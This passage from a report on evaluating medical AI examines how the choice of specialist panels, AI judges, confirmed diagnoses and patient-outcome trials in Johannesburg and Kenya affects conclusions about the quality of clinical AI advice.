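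Two groups of cardiologists would probably differ much less than experts and crowdworkers do. The experts also followed a different procedure, working in two rounds and able to see each other's first scores during the second. Narayanan checked 13 collections used to validate judges and found that few release separate ratings from two panels.

In medicine, the choice of reference can matter even when both evaluators are qualified. In Afrasyab's study of missing information, Grok 4.3 was 14 percentage points too lenient compared with the stricter clinician's verdicts and four points too strict compared with the other clinician's. Afrasyab could not recruit a third outside clinician, and one more opinion would hardly have shown which of the two was closer to most doctors.

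### Retraining a judge on another panel's ratings

Buckley and colleagues suggest a way to use a second panel's ratings more widely. Their judge, PrecepTron, learned one panel's standards from a few scored cases, so researchers could "swap out" those preferences by training another copy on a different panel's scores. The second panel could be specialists instead of generalists, or local physicians who score a small part of a national test. Both copies would then grade all the answers, and researchers could see whether the conclusions changed.

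This would be most useful for re-examining old studies whose evaluators are no longer available. If a chatbot beat physicians by the generalists' standards but not by the specialists', readers would know that the result depended on who graded it. Buckley and colleagues proposed this comparison but did not carry it out. Their existing copies can't be used for it because the team trained a separate copy for each rubric, so the copies differ in their task as well as in their graders.

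The comparison could also miss a real difference. Suppose generalists would average 4.1 on a set of answers and specialists 3.8. If training moves each copy's scores only halfway from the original model's to its panel's, the copies will differ by 0.15 points instead of 0.30. Researchers would therefore need to check both copies on answers that each panel rated but neither copy was trained on. On some tasks, PrecepTron's errors could be larger than the difference between two panels.

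Researchers don't need to retrain the judge if they only want to estimate the second panel's average rating for the current system. They can have that panel rate a random sample of the answers and use prediction-powered inference with the existing judge. With or without retraining, the result is only as representative as the second panel.

### When specialists are wrong

The profession's average rating, which this report has so far treated as the correct answer, can be wrong. Suppose a new trial shows that a common heart drug harms some patients, and only 20% of cardiologists have read it. An AI system that advises against the drug for those patients would be right, but 80% of a perfectly representative panel might mark it down. A convenience panel from a research hospital could rate the advice more accurately if its members were more likely than other cardiologists to have read the trial.

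If *T* is the rating that an answer would deserve if all the facts were known, the error has a third part:

$$\bar{J} - T = (\bar{J} - \bar{P}) + (\bar{P} - \theta) + (\theta - T)$$

Better sampling reduces only the middle part. The last part matters more as AI systems improve, because a larger share of their disagreements with specialists may be the specialists' mistakes. If a panel is right on 85 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a system is right on 95, and their errors are unrelated, the system will match the panel on only about 82. A system that copied all the panel's answers, including its 15 mistakes, would match it on all 100.

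Specialists may also favour some answers for reasons unrelated to quality, as the Rwandan clinicians seemed to do with answers written by people. But when the AI disagrees with specialists, researchers need other evidence before concluding that the AI is right, which they can get, for example, by asking more experienced specialists.

### The senior panels in Johannesburg

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) did this with patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Ten AI models, all since superseded, diagnosed cases from the patients' notes, test results and scans. A jury of three AI judges scored the models' diagnoses against those of the specialist panels, as in the study by Rouillard and colleagues, which used the same 300 panel-reviewed cases.

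The two most senior panels then reviewed 20 cases, half in adults and half in children, on which the models had scored worst against the original panels. They could see both the panel's and the models' diagnoses. The jury used the senior panels' diagnoses as the new reference and scored everyone against it, on a composite scale from 1 to 5:

| Source of diagnosis | Average score | Estimated chance that it is better than the original panels |
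|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.29 | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 3.22 | 97.4% |
| Average of all ten models | 2.93 | Not reported |
| Original specialist panels | 2.57 | – |
| Grok 4.1, the lowest-scoring model | 2.48 | 39.8% |
| Doctors on the ward | 2.25 | 15.0% |

Nine of the ten models scored above the original panels, although one caption in the paper says seven. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had a clear lead. Claude Opus 4.1 was ahead by a negligible 0.03 points.

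The choice of cases favoured the models. The models' scores were already at their lowest, so a new reference was likely to raise them. The original panels had matched the old reference by definition, so a new one could only lower their scores. Still, if the senior panels had agreed with the original panels in most cases, the original panels would have stayed well ahead. The result is good evidence that some of the original diagnoses were wrong, or at least that more experienced specialists would reject them.

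This result is much weaker evidence that the models are better diagnosticians than specialists in general. The 20 cases are 6.7% of the 300, and nobody reviewed the cases on which the panels and models agreed, where both could have made the same mistake. The models' diagnoses may have influenced the senior panels, which could also be wrong. AI judges also produced the scores, and they may have favored the models' way of presenting a diagnosis.

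A stronger design would add a random sample of the other cases, have the senior specialists diagnose each patient before seeing any other opinion, and hide which diagnoses came from AI. Reviewing disagreements is still worthwhile, because the jury had rated 10% to 18% of each model's diagnoses as a serious risk to patients, and some of these apparent failures may have been the panels' errors. The review also showed that the models had received the radiology reports as images too small to read, so Bassett and colleagues reran all the cases.

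Qualified people can also differ considerably in their judgments. When the specialists rescored 30 of the AI diagnoses without seeing the patients' records, the rank correlation between their scores and the original panels' scores was only 0.40 for diagnosis and 0.29 for patient safety, though 30 diagnoses are too few for a precise estimate.

### Consensus, confirmed diagnoses and patient outcomes

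Discussion among specialists can correct an oversight, such as a test result that one of them missed. It also raises agreement, whether or not it improves accuracy. According to Narayanan, Krippendorff's alpha among SummEval's experts rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after they saw each other's scores. The experts may have noticed real mistakes or deferred to one another. In either case, reaching a consensus does not make an unrepresentative group of specialists representative.

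A biopsy, laboratory test or later course of an illness can show that a diagnosis was wrong even if every specialist accepted it. Such evidence suits questions with one right answer, but it is of little use in judging whether advice was clear, or whether a doctor should have treated a patient before the result arrived. Doctors also order confirmatory tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, so the confirmed cases may leave out patients whose disease everyone missed. Researchers can avoid this by testing all patients, as Abaluck and colleagues did for malaria in Nigeria, but that is expensive.

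Patient outcomes are the measure closest to the purpose of medicine. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured them at 16 clinics in Kenya. Patients at these clinics mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In the trial, 52 officers had an AI tool that checked their notes and raised green, yellow or red alerts, while 51 worked without it. Together they saw 9,691 patients.

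Experienced family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the records. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI as without it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

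The trial neither confirms nor refutes the physicians' favourable ratings. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more. About 98% of patients did well without AI, so there were few failures for better care to prevent. The trial also found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of the improvement in ratings may have come from better-written records, because officers could copy the tool's text into their notes.

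An earlier study at the same group of clinics had a similar result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits and found no significant difference in the outcomes patients reported. OpenAI, which helped run the study, reports that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, as rated by physicians.

The main obstacle to measuring outcomes is the number of patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, with the same allowance for differences between officers, a trial would need

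$$2 \times 1.5 \times \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.016 \times 0.984)}{0.004^2} \approx 52{,}000 \text{ patients}$$

For rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions, simulations cited by Agweyu and colleagues put the number above 100,000. Trials are also slow. This one tested GPT-4o in the spring and summer of 2025 and appeared in June 2026, when much better models were available.

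Outcomes are more practical to use when the event is common and the AI system directly targets it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI system read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group had died. A system that answers every kind of medical question has no comparable single outcome.

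Outcome trials do not remove the need for specialists' judgment either. In Kenya, two physicians from a panel of six reviewed each reported event to decide whether it counted as a treatment failure, and a third decided if they could not agree. They did not know whether the officer had used AI, and they judged events against fixed criteria, which is easier than judging advice.

Because trials are demanding, Raman and colleagues recommend evaluating in stages. Researchers would begin with a benchmark, list what it assumes about users and their decisions, and test those assumptions before relying on the score. One assumption is that higher ratings lead to better outcomes, which researchers can test only with outcome data from a new or existing trial.

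### Questions that need a representative panel

For some questions, the target population's opinion is the correct answer. If a hospital wants to know whether its nurses would find an AI system's advice acceptable, no laboratory test can prove the nurses wrong. The same is true of whether patients find an answer respectful, or how much risk they would accept to avoid an operation, so the panel for those questions should consist of patients. In all these cases the third part of the error is zero, and the main danger is an unrepresentative panel.

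The Kenyan trial shows why the choice of population matters. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool raised a red alert, and rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The physicians considered most of the officers' decisions unjustified, and they may have been right. But a developer trying to predict whether officers would use the tool would have learned more from a representative sample of officers.

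Whether an AI's advice fits local conditions is partly a matter of fact. One well-informed pharmacist can say whether a clinic stocks a drug, and surveying 100 doctors would add nothing. Written guidelines can settle other points, but they are not enough. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier period at the Kenyan clinics. The AI's guidance on managing patients matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet the physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. In 67 of those 115 cases, the harmful recommendation ended up in the final record.

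Whether advice is workable is harder to establish because it varies from place to place. A doctor in Nairobi may think it reasonable to send a patient for a scan, while a colleague in a rural district knows that the journey takes a day and costs a week's wages. A panel recruited at city hospitals would miss this, and so would an AI judge trained on that panel's ratings.
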